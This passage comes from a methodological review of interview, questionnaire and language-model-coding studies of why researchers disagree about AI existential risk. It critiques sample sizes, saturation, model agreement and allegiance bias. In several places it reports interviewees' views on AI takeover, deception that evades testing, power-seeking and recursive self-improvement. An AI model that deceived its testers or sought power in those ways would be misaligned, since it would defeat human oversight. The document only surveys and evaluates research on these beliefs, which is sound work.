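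The forced ranking also deals with people who agree with everything, since they can't put every statement at the top. But it hides how strongly participants agree or disagree. A researcher who finds all the objections weak and one who finds them all convincing could produce identical rankings, so the team should also ask for ordinary ratings. And because these studies usually have few participants, chosen for the variety of their opinions, the size of each group is weak evidence of how common its view is. To measure that, the team would have to describe the viewpoints to a large random sample of researchers and ask which came closest to their own.

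## Small interview studies of people close to the question

Field's questionnaire recorded what people believed but gave them little room to explain it, so he returned to interviews for his next study. In August and September 2025, he interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research. The worry behind the study is an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI faster and faster until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

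### How the 25 came to take part

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed. Seven had written papers that came up in searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion". Eight came from relevant conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves. The other ten were professional contacts from MATS, a training programme in AI safety research, or people whom earlier participants had recommended (snowball sampling).

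All three routes favour people already interested in the subject and would seldom reach a researcher who finds the idea too silly to write about. Snowball sampling is also weak because people tend to know others who think as they do. Field sensibly asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, but this only reaches critics the participants know. Still, the contacts and referrals can't explain the whole result. Even if all ten people found that way named the risk, at least ten of the other fifteen did too.

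Seven participants worked at the companies that build the most advanced systems, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field asked what automated AI research would look like, then what companies would do with it, and finally about risks and rules. His list of questions contains none of the counter-arguments that Gates used in 2022, but he often asked what evidence would change a person's mind. Participants had discussed the subject for most of the interview before he asked how this risk compared with others. The 20 out of 25 is therefore very different from the UCL result, for which people had to think of a worry themselves.

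The team also defined automated research loosely, to avoid leading participants towards one scenario. The definition covered any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, whereas an earlier one required a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. A good coding assistant might meet the loose definition but not the strict one, so participants who disagreed about how close automation was may have had different systems in mind.

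Field developed the themes alone after reading the transcripts. He used Claude to sort participants into categories for the charts, with "unsure" as one of the options. ("Language models that extract arguments from podcast interviews" covers how well models do such work.) The published example of his instructions to Claude included the kind of organisation the speaker worked for. As with the taggers in 2022, that background could affect the labels, here by exaggerating the difference between universities and companies. Field could delete that line, run the transcripts again and see whether the charts change.

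### Whether improvements compound

The interviewees in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) accepted that AI can help to develop AI, but they disagreed mainly about whether each improvement would speed up the next. In an invented example, a company needs 12 months to build its next system, and each system cuts the time needed for the following one by a third. The next two systems take 8 months and a little over 5, and if the pattern continues, any number of generations would fit into 36 months. But if every generation needs at least six months of experiments on scarce computers, there can never be more than two a year. Participants mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in 5.

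Of the 21 people with a clear view, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. One professor described research as a "humongous search" through design choices and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Others pointed to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. A company researcher assumed this length would double every four months and guessed that five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. That would take 20 months, until about spring 2027.

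Most of the doubts were about research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that it is hard to train a model to produce a field-changing idea because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance. Two participants thought AI would easily generate ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. A system that produced one brilliant idea among thousands of useless ones would resolve doubts about its creativity but not about its judgement.

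People who voiced doubts were often worried too. Sixteen transcripts contain scepticism about explosive growth, and 20 people named the risk as severe, so at least 11 did both. They may think a slower version would also be dangerous, or that even a small chance of an explosion is serious. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The PhD student who doubted that current models could have field-changing ideas still expected that within a year or two AI would substantially improve how models are trained.

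The researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while the academics were more divided and more sceptical of explosive growth. With groups of seven and nine people, chance could produce quite a large gap. For example, if six of the seven and four of the nine saw a clear path, a gap at least that wide would still occur about one time in seven between groups that held the same views.

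The interviews are more useful for their explanations of the divide. Participants suggested that believers leave universities to join the companies, and that people inside the companies have watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics said that companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Participants also described pressure on academics to appear sceptical. One professor said that academics treat a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If these accounts are right, some academics may be more worried than they admit to their colleagues.

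These explanations could all be partly true, and one round of interviews can't separate them. A team could interview people shortly before they move from a university to a company and again a year later. If they already expected rapid automation before the move, that would suggest that believers choose to join. If their views changed afterwards, the cause would be something about working there, whether evidence or incentives. The divide also isn't strict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics such as Hinton and Bengio.

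Asking people what would change their minds is a good way to find the beliefs their disagreement depends on, and 22 transcripts include an answer about milestones or evidence. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who names a milestone today can explain it away when it is reached. Interviewing the same 25 people again would show how many of them do this.

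### Secret systems and red lines

Some of the summaries of the study go further than its detailed results.

| Subject | In the abstract | In the results |
|---|---|---|
| Who will use the strongest systems | 17 of 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve them for internal use | Of 20 with a clear answer, 10 expected internal use, 4 public release and 6 something in between |
| Most frequent concerns | Concentration of power, and faster progress behind closed doors | Concentration of power in 6 transcripts, making other AI risks worse in 18, society failing to keep up in 17 |
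| Transparency | Almost all favoured measures to increase it | 5 clearly preferred it to fixed limits |

The six people with mixed views and the ten who expected internal use add up to 16, so the 17 must come from a different count. A person can favour both transparency and fixed limits, so the figures on transparency are consistent. But the paper gives no count for "almost all", and by August 2026 Field was writing that interviewees "universally agreed" on the need for visibility.

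The reasons people gave are more informative than these totals. In 12 transcripts, participants said that companies would keep their best systems to themselves to avoid helping competitors. In ten, they said that companies would rather use limited computing power for their own research than for customers. One former company researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might do as much research as $1 million in salaries. In six, participants feared that rivals could copy a released model, for example by training their own on its answers.

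On the other side, people in ten transcripts argued that companies need revenue. A startup founder thought researchers who worry about superintelligence forget that their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. Participants also expected governments to intervene (seven transcripts) or secrets to leak (three). Field now thinks companies and governments increasingly keep the more powerful models to themselves, and mentions that the US government temporarily suspended access to one of Anthropic's models in 2026.

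Participants also disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. The main difficulty is that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" is more closely tied to the danger, but people would argue about whether a system had crossed it. Participants also worried that a limit set too early would block harmless progress and one set too late would be useless. Even so, a former company researcher saw some merit in a crude rule, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The alternative participants usually suggested was requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

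### What 20 out of 25 can show

In the paper's limitations section, the team acknowledges that the sample was not random, that only one person developed the codes, and that opinions may change. The team also says it makes no definite claims about consensus among AI researchers.

A confidence interval shows how little 25 people could reveal about the field even if the sample had been random. Twenty out of 25 is 80%. A true share p is compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, if

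|0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 25)

This holds for every p from 61% to 91%. So even with a perfect sample, the study couldn't distinguish a field where a bit more than half of researchers see a severe risk from one where nearly all do.

The formula also assumes that the team drew each person independently and with equal probability from a defined population. Field had no list of the population, and people who recommend each other may share opinions, in which case ten of them provide less information than ten people drawn independently. The interval also doesn't account for non-response bias. If people who thought the risk severe were three times as likely to accept as the rest, their true share among those invited would be about 57%, which is outside the interval.

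Later evidence shows that the concern extends well beyond Field's contacts. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July 2026 statement in which employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatures show that many employees were willing to say this publicly, but not what share of employees agree, because nobody knows how many read the statement and decided not to sign.

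Small studies are much better at showing which reasons exist than how common they are. If a share p of researchers would give a certain reason, the chance of hearing it at least once in n random interviews is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Among earlier studies of automated AI research, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* covered eight people, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* covered five.

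| Interviews | Reason held by 10% | Held by 5% | Held by 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 34% | 15% |
| 25 | 93% | 72% | 40% |
| 97 | Over 99% | 99% | 86% |

With 25 interviews, a team will probably hear any reason that one researcher in ten would give, but it will miss many rarer ones. This assumes that interviewees are selected at random and mention their reasons when they get the chance.

### When to stop interviewing

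Interviewers often justify their sample size by saying they reached saturation, the point at which new interviews add no new codes. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to a 1967 book by Glaser and Strauss. They were writing about how to build theories, and used the term for the point at which more data no longer help develop a category. Other researchers later applied it to interviews of every kind.

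Studies that measured when saturation occurs have produced different numbers. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson reached it by the twelfth of 60 interviews, with fairly similar people and a narrow subject. Francis and colleagues reached it at the seventeenth, while Hagaman and Wutich needed 20 to 40 interviews for themes that ran across several sites and cultures. Twenty-five interviews may therefore be plenty for one kind of researcher, but Field divided his among companies, universities and nonprofits.

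Francis and colleagues suggest analysing an initial set of, say, ten interviews, then stopping once three more in a row bring nothing new. This makes the decision to stop easy to check, but three interviews are a weak test. A reason that one in ten researchers would give has a 73% chance of not coming up in three interviews, and a 25% chance of not coming up in all thirteen.

Critics also question the concept of saturation itself. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, found four distinct approaches to it and inconsistent use, and Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, note that researchers have not agreed on a minimum number of interviews. One problem is that saturation depends on the codebook. With one broad code for "AI needs a breakthrough first", Field would have reached saturation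 in fewer interviews than with separate codes for memory, creativity and judgement. Researchers also can't infer from saturation in one group what people outside it think. A hundred interviews with people who write papers on intelligence explosions might never turn up the reasons of someone who refuses to discuss the subject.

Field and colleagues don't say whether they reached saturation. They could estimate how much they missed by counting the ideas that came up in only one interview. If the interviews took place in random order, each such idea had a 1 in 25 chance of first appearing in the last one. If there were ten such ideas, the last interview would have added 0.4 new ones on average, so the team could expect to find another within about three more interviews. This estimate would be more useful to readers than a claim of saturation, because it shows roughly what another week of interviewing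 would have gained.

### Disagreement among people who are already worried

Two other studies interviewed only people concerned about AI risk. They show how much these people disagree with each other, but can't explain why other researchers are unconcerned. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them for their seniority, for a variety of opinions and backgrounds, and because they were easy to reach. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, but nobody from MIRI was available to interview.

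| View | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could take over, roughly as the usual story has it | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

Many topics didn't come up in every interview. Eight of the 17 interviewees have no recorded position on the takeover story, so the share who accept it could be anywhere from 41% to 88%.

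One of the two who rejected it, Alex Turner, argued, like Thorstad, that language models usually understand what people mean. Turner thought an AI might still take over, but only because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. She therefore wanted developers to release their models openly, so that ordinary people would have powerful AI too. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open models as the main existential threat. A survey would count both Belrose and this interviewee as worried, but they want opposite policies. David Krueger, who later worked with Field on the 25 interviews, was also among the 17. The section "When the research team has a view of its own" discusses how researchers' own views can affect a study.

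Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, drew on interviews with six researchers, all working to reduce that risk. The team lacked the resources for a representative sample, so it chose people who knew the evidence well. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* warns that these interviewees have an incentive to see the evidence as stronger than it is. Even so, most of the six thought the evidence that AI systems would develop bad goals and seek power was at least somewhat speculative or uncertain. Their doubts are more credible because they run against that incentive.

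They also differed about what the main danger was and what the evidence for it was. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% to 10%. He attributed only about half of the existential risk to misalignment and much of the rest to misuse. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gave about 10% for the next 15 years and considered misaligned power-seeking the central threat. According to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she based her view about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples from real systems.

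A third, anonymous researcher expected competition between ever more capable systems to push people aside. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, this person gives extinction by 2100 a 25% chance but permanent human disempowerment an 85% chance, so a survey about extinction alone would miss most of the worry. The researcher also said this view hardly depended on what AI systems could do at the time. The incidents of 2026 could therefore have changed Krakovna's estimate a good deal but barely changed this researcher's.

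## Language models that extract arguments from podcast interviews

Researchers who want more than a few dozen long interviews can use existing recordings. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) uses the Lex Fridman podcast, on which Fridman usually talks to a guest for two or three hours and often asks about AI. The team had language models extract the guests' arguments and look for the points where worried and unworried guests first disagree. The paper's first version came out in December 2025, and a revision from September 2026 covers 493 episodes. In the revision, disagreements about existential risk start with beliefs about causes or the future more often than with facts or values.

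### From three hours of talk to a list of premises

In the first version, GPT-4.1 divided each transcript into stretches of 10 to 20 minutes, each on one subject. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately summarised what the guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's remarks. GPT-4.1 compared their summaries with the transcript and wrote a final one. DeepSeek and Claude then separately extracted arguments from that summary, and GPT-4.1 chose between their results or wrote its own. The revision also uses two models that work separately and a third that decides.

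Each argument has a conclusion and the premises that support it. The team sorts premises into five types (the examples here are invented).

| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Something is or was the case | "Developers test these systems before release." |
| Forecast | Something will happen, with no reason given | "AI will run most companies by 2050." |
| Cause | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | "Competition makes companies skip tests." |
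| Definition | What a term covers | "A system that can't learn new tasks isn't AGI." |
| Value | Something is good or bad | "Losing control of our future would be terrible." |

The models also add unstated premises that a guest's argument seems to need, much as a human coder might infer from "we test these systems" that the tests work.

The team cares about types of disagreement because it thinks research can settle a disagreement about causes, while a disagreement about values may need negotiation. The evidence for this is fairly thin. *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) told Americans about two managers who disagreed over a daycare centre or a cleaner technology. Participants thought the managers were less likely to reach agreement if they differed about the company's moral duty than if they differed about whether the plan would work. But the gap was only about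 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and two earlier experiments had not found it. The study also measured onlookers' guesses about invented managers rather than how people resolve real disagreements.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe are at opposite ends of the range, both appeared on the podcast in 2024. The team's first version included the arguments extracted from their interviews.

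LeCun concludes that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence that wipes out humanity is implausible. The models list 12 premises for this conclusion, including that AGI will arrive gradually, that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to dominate, and that designers can control how AI behaves. Another premise is that society will improve its safeguards as systems improve, much as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. The models inferred one of the links between these premises, which is that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures.

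Yampolskiy concludes that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic and that nobody could adequately control it. His argument has 31 premises, including that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, that a single failure could be fatal and irreversible, and that no test can rule out deception by the system being tested. He also says that nobody designs AI's behaviour directly, because AI emerges from a training process that people poorly understand.

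The models then look for premises that conflict and check whether each conflict depends on another. A conflict that doesn't is called a root. In the first version, the models had to pick one root for each pair. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, they picked the conflict between LeCun's premise that design can control AI and Yampolskiy's premise that control is impossible. The two also disagree about whether catastrophe is plausible, but that isn't a root because it follows from what they think about control.

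In the revision, the models mark every conflict as a root or as dependent on another, so a pair can have several roots. A reader could make a case for three in these two lists:

- **Control:** can designers determine how a very capable system behaves?
- **Time:** will people be able to learn from failures, or could the first serious one be the last?
- **Motives:** would an intelligent system have any reason to deceive people or seek power over them?

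Someone could agree with LeCun about motives and with Yampolskiy about time, which is a good reason not to reduce each pair to a single root disagreement.

The models labelled the conflict about control as one of fact, which is doubtful. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim that people could never control one is closer to a forecast. LeCun's claim that design controls behaviour fits the team's definition of a cause. That definition includes the phrase "leads to", yet the models also labelled "Intelligence does not inherently lead to a desire for domination" as a fact. The main result is about how many roots are causes and how many are facts, so confusing the two could change it a good deal.

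### How often each type is a root

A count of roots means little unless we know how common each type of premise is. LeCun and Yampolskiy have 43 premises between them: 20 facts, 8 causes, 6 forecasts, 5 values and 4 definitions. If their root were picked at random from these premises, it would be a fact 47% of the time and a cause 19% of the time. The team calculates these shares for every pair and uses their average as a baseline. It also averages the actual shares of roots across pairs, so a pair with four roots counts the same as a pair with one.

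For existential risk, the revision compares 7,477 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions.

| Type | Share of roots | Baseline | Gap in points | 95% interval if pairs were independent | 95% interval from resampling conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 | 10.6 to 12.4 | 6.4 to 16.9 |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 | 14.2 to 15.7 | 11.1 to 19.0 |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 | −20.3 to −18.9 | −23.5 to −15.6 |
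| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 | −5.9 to −4.9 | −7.9 to −2.7 |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 | −1.9 to −1.1 | −3.9 to 1.5 |

Causes are the most common roots, but forecasts exceed their baseline by more.

The two columns of intervals differ because the 7,477 pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. One optimistic conclusion can appear in up to 106 pairs, and if the models misread it, all of those pairs contain the mistake. A test that treats the pairs as independent counts that mistake as up to 106 separate pieces of evidence.

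To avoid this, the team resampled the conclusions 2,000 times, each time drawing 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions at random, with repeats allowed. If LeCun's conclusion was drawn twice and Yampolskiy's three times, their pair counted six times. If either was not drawn, the pair dropped out. The interval for causes became six times as wide, about what 200 independent pairs would give. The gap for definitions had looked overwhelmingly significant, but now it could easily be zero. Even these intervals may be slightly too narrow, because some guests contributed several conclusions and the team resampled those separately. Resampling each guest's conclusions together would fix this.

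The baseline has a weakness. All five value premises in the example come from Yampolskiy's side, and the models inferred every one. LeCun would surely accept one of them, "Humanity being destroyed is bad". In the first version, guests had left more than 90% of value premises unstated. Such premises raise the baseline for values but give no one anything to dispute, so it isn't surprising that values fall below it. Speakers also tend to choose facts they expect listeners to accept, which may explain much of the gap for facts.

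Comparing the roots with all the conflicts avoids this problem. Disagreements about causes make up 40.1% of roots and 36.9% of all conflicts, while disagreements about values make up 11.1% of roots and about 16% of all conflicts. So the pattern mostly comes from what guests disagree about, and only a little from which conflicts the models chose as roots. This is reassuring because the choice of roots is hard to check. The method can also find disagreements about values where they seem more likely. They made up 29.6% of roots in the debate about AI and human relationships, which includes questions such as whether AI companions are good for lonely people.

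### What changed between the two versions

The revision added episodes, used many more conclusions, and allowed several roots per pair. Some results for existential risk changed a lot, but others stayed nearly the same.

| Share of roots | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 18.8% | 19.0% |
| Definition | 17.3% | 4.0% |
| Value | 1.2% | 11.1% |

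The share for values rose ninefold, to 11.1%. That makes it harder to maintain the team's claim, in the first version, that neither of the debates it studied involved significant disagreement about moral values. But the revised values category covers more than morality. When the team relabelled a few conflicts by hand, it put one about whether anyone can validly assign probabilities to extinction in this category, along with one about whether the argument for AI risk is testable. Both are judgements about reasoning, and people with the same moral values could still disagree about them.

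The results on jobs changed too. In the first version, 59% of the roots in that debate were causes, based on just 39 pairs. In the revision, which has 833 pairs, 48% are forecasts and 38% are causes. The first version also found that optimists gave shorter arguments than people with neutral conclusions, with a smaller share of causal premises. Neither difference is significant in the revision.

In both versions, causes and forecasts together make up about two thirds of the roots on existential risk. That total is more trustworthy than the split between them, which depends partly on how far the host pressed each guest. By the team's definition, a forecast comes without a reason. If a guest says "AI will never take over" and Fridman moves on, a conflict about that claim counts as a forecast, but if Fridman asks why and the guest explains, it may count as a conflict about causes.

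### The arguments behind the labels

The revision also groups arguments that describe much the same causal chain and counts how many guests made each one. The table lists the most common argument on each of three questions the team considers central. On the first question, a warning about AI that improves itself tied with the argument listed.

| Question | Most common optimistic argument | Most common pessimistic argument |
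|---|---|---|
| How quickly could AI become powerful enough to be decisive? | Current progress is narrow and gradual, and general intelligence may need new breakthroughs (10 guests) | Technology grows faster than human wisdom and oversight (10 guests) |
| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it? | AI did not evolve, so it lacks the drives that make humans seek dominance (5 guests) | A superintelligence with the wrong goals pushes humanity aside (12 guests) |
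| Does the danger come from people or from AI acting by itself? | AI is a tool, and the danger lies in how people use it (8 guests) | A few organisations or states use AI to control everyone else (7 guests) |

In the paper's first version, the team traced most of these disputes to one difference. Optimists treat AI as something people design, while pessimists treat it as something that emerges from training with properties nobody planned. That difference fits LeCun and Yampolskiy well, but not the last row of the table, where both sides worry about people. The eight guests who call AI a tool count as optimists about existential risk, but their extracted argument attributes "civilizational danger" to human misuse, so a guest labeled "optimistic" can still be quite frightened.

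### Guests, dates and public speech

Many guests do not work on AI. One pair on existential risk sets the film director Alex Garland against the television host Tucker Carlson, and another sets Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, against the martial artist Ryan Hall. Guests from the arts and media were more likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. The method gives each conclusion roughly equal weight, so a comedian's remark can count as much as an argument a researcher has developed for twenty years. Rerunning the analysis with only AI researchers would make it more relevant to their disagreement, though the intervals would widen again.

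The paired interviews can also be years apart. Garland's is from 2020 and Carlson's from 2024, and some pairs have a wider gap. A guest who said in 2019 that advanced AI was nowhere in sight may have agreed with the other guest in the pair by 2025. Opinion on the podcast did shift, since the odds of a pessimistic conclusion were about 47% higher after ChatGPT's release than before. The team could check how much this matters by comparing only guests who appeared within a year of each other.

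Guests also speak to a very large audience, which adds to the pressures on company staff and academics that Field's interviewees described. To account for this, Truong and colleagues aim to describe the reasons people give in public, and they assume that guests try to be coherent but not that they are sincere.

For the same reason, a root is not necessarily a crux. LeCun might concede that nobody could control a superintelligence and still feel calm because he expects one to be a long way off. To find out, someone would have to ask him what would change his mind. Opponents who asked each other this reached a conclusion similar to the podcast study's, as "Opponents who study their disagreement together" describes.

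### What the human reviewers checked

Two student reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments and found no invented content in any of them, which is the strongest figure in support of the method. But the review was not blind, and the students did it after extracting arguments from 30 summaries themselves. A reviewer who sees a fluent argument beside its source summary only has to decide whether it is acceptable, so two quite different versions of the same argument could both pass. A harder test would be to compare the students' own lists with the models' lists and count the premises that appear in only one of them.

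The students also worked from summaries, so they could not notice anything the summaries left out or distorted. This matters most for inferred premises. In the first version, about 96% of arguments contained at least one, and guests had left about half of the causal premises unstated. The models fill such gaps on the assumption that the guest's reasoning is complete, but several premises may complete it equally well, and the guest might reject the one supplied. The team could report how many roots rest on two premises that the guests stated.

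The later steps have less support. The team reports no independent human coding of the types of conflict or of which conflicts are roots. They inspected 31 of the 21,524 conflicts across three debates because the models had given these either two types at once or a label outside the five types. They relabelled 11 and excluded 20. This check would not have caught a conflict assigned to the wrong one of the five types.

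The evidence for those steps is therefore how often the models agreed with each other. These are the rates for existential risk.

| Decision | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three models agreed on whether a pair disagrees | 86.4% |
| Both workers found the conflict | 74.2% |
| Both workers also located it at exactly the same point | 59.9% |
| Type of conflict, when the models had matched on the conflict | 84.6% |
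| Both workers matched the final decision on whether it is a root | 72.5% |

The 84.6% agreement is good. Labels assigned at random, at the rates in this study, would match about 26% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement is about 0.79. But a disagreement at any step can change the result. If the agreement rates for finding a conflict, choosing its type and deciding whether it is a root are independent, the two workers agree on all three for only about 46% of conflicts. The third model settles the rest. When its answer matches both workers' answers, the match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the model was given those answers first.

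### Errors that models share

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It found shared errors across models, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Coding text is a different task, so the correlation there could be lower or higher.

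Here is what such a correlation would do to two coders who are each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no code.

| Correlation between their errors | They agree | Both are wrong | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.5% | 2.3% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 79.6% | 4.8% | 6% |
| 0.77 | 94.1% | 12.1% | 13% |

The coders in the bottom row are no more accurate than the others, though they look the most reliable, and about one in eight of the labels they agree on is wrong. Using DeepSeek, Claude and GPT was sensible because they come from different developers, but they can still agree on wrong labels.

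According to Truong and colleagues, an earlier test found that language models identify the source of a conflict nearly as well as people do, but attribute it to differences in causal beliefs too often. If the models used here share this error, it could inflate the main result, that causal beliefs are the most common root of disagreement. For example, if only 28.6% of roots were really causal beliefs, the models could produce the reported 40.1% by mislabelling about 16% of the others. The same error would also raise the baseline, because the models label the premises too, so it may not explain the whole gap between the reported share and the baseline. Measuring how much it explains would require human labels.

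### Changing the model or the prompt

Language models can be very good coders on simpler tasks. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) cites studies in which they outperformed crowd workers at labelling text, and expert coders at labelling political posts on social media. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) found that people were still better suited to complex tasks in which a text can have several labels. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result may no longer hold. But labelling a post is easier than extracting a chain of premises, adding the unstated ones and finding where two chains first conflict, so a model's accuracy on posts is weak evidence of how well it can do this.

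A conclusion can also depend on the choice of model and prompt in ways that a model's average accuracy doesn't show. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tried many combinations of model and prompt on hypotheses where the groups did not differ. For 94.4% of these hypotheses, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. Someone looking for a false result could have found one that often, but an honest team that chose its prompt in advance would go wrong much less often. The risk was lower with larger models, and requiring the same result from several combinations made false results harder to produce.

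The podcast team could apply that remedy by running the whole procedure with other models and other wordings, then publishing every result. The two versions of the study give a rough idea of how much the results would change, though the data changed along with the procedure. The share for facts would probably stay near 19%, but the shares for values and definitions could move by ten points or more.

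### Correcting the count with a human-coded sample

A team can keep the speed of language models and still remove their average error. It draws a random sample of the texts, has people code them without seeing the models' labels, and measures the difference. Then:

corrected share = models' share in all texts + (people's share in the sample − models' share in the sample)

Suppose the models label 40% of all conflicts causal, and people then code a random sample of 400 of these conflicts. In the sample, the models label 160 causal (40%) and the people label 132 causal (33%). The corrected share is 40% + (33% − 40%), or 33%. This calculation doesn't require the models to be accurate, but poor models make the estimate less precise.

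The precision depends on how many individual labels differ. Suppose the models wrongly called 44 conflicts causal and missed 16, for the net difference of 28. The 95% margin is then about 3.7 points either way, compared with 4.6 points for a team that used the 400 human labels alone. If the models had wrongly added only 14 and missed 6, the margin would shrink to about 2.2 points. These margins cover only coding errors, not the additional uncertainty from having just 193 conclusions.

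Design-based supervised learning, which *Large Language Model Hacking* discusses, extends this to averages, comparisons between groups and regressions. The team decides in advance how likely each text is to enter the sample. It can choose difficult or rare cases more often, as long as it gives them correspondingly less weight. For example, a sampled conflict about definitions stands for 10 conflicts if it had a 10% chance of selection, and one about causes stands for 50 if it had a 2% chance.

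For the podcast study, people should code whole pairs of arguments so they can also find conflicts that all the models missed. They should get the full transcripts with the pairs so they can catch errors in the summaries.

The method corrects the models towards the human coders, who make mistakes too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* addresses that problem. Such mistakes could well occur here, because people may share the models' bias towards causes. When Koçak and colleagues told participants only that two managers disagreed, the participants rated a difference about causes as more likely than one about values (3.9 versus 3.5 on a five-point scale). The coders would therefore need a codebook with clear rules for distinguishing the types.

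The work would be feasible. If judging the type of one conflict takes two minutes, a person would need about 650 hours to judge all 19,499 conflicts on existential risk, but only 13 hours for a sample of 400. Coding whole pairs from transcripts would take much longer, though still far less than doing the entire study by hand. In a study as small as Field's, which had 25 interviews, a person can code every transcript and use a language model as the second coder.

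## When the research team has a view of its own

The teams that design the studies and the people who check a language model's labels also have opinions about AI risk. Researcher allegiance is a team's prior commitment to one of the views it is studying. Psychologists have measured it most often in psychotherapy trials, where the person testing a therapy may well have invented it.

### Researchers who test their own therapies

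Raters usually measure allegiance by reading a trial's published report and scoring how strongly its authors favour one therapy. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) used a scale from 0 to 5. An author scored 5 for developing the therapy and also training or supervising the therapists, 4 for only developing it, and 1 to 3 for weaker ties. Two raters read the introduction, methods and references without looking at the results, and agreed on 216 of the 240 trials.

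Therapies did better in trials with an author who favoured them. Across 30 meta-analyses, the odds ratio in the therapy's favour was 1.31 times as large in those trials as in the others, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.66. If 30% of patients recover without a therapy, and the therapy doubles the odds of recovery in trials by neutral researchers, about 46% of treated patients would recover in those trials and 53% in trials with an author who favoured it. But in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, therapies did worse in the trials with an author who favoured them.

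Knowing the results can affect ratings of allegiance based on published reports, because authors usually finish a report after they have the results and may introduce a therapy more warmly if it did well. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) therefore added ratings by colleagues who knew the researcher well and researchers' ratings of themselves for 29 treatment comparisons. Together, the three measures explained 69% of the variation in outcomes.

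Later work found a much weaker link. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, which explains about 7% of the variation in results. With that correlation, a trial above the median for allegiance to a therapy will also be above the median for that therapy's results about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation also varied with the reviewers' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance causes bias, so their views may have biased their findings.

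### Do researchers simply back the better therapy?

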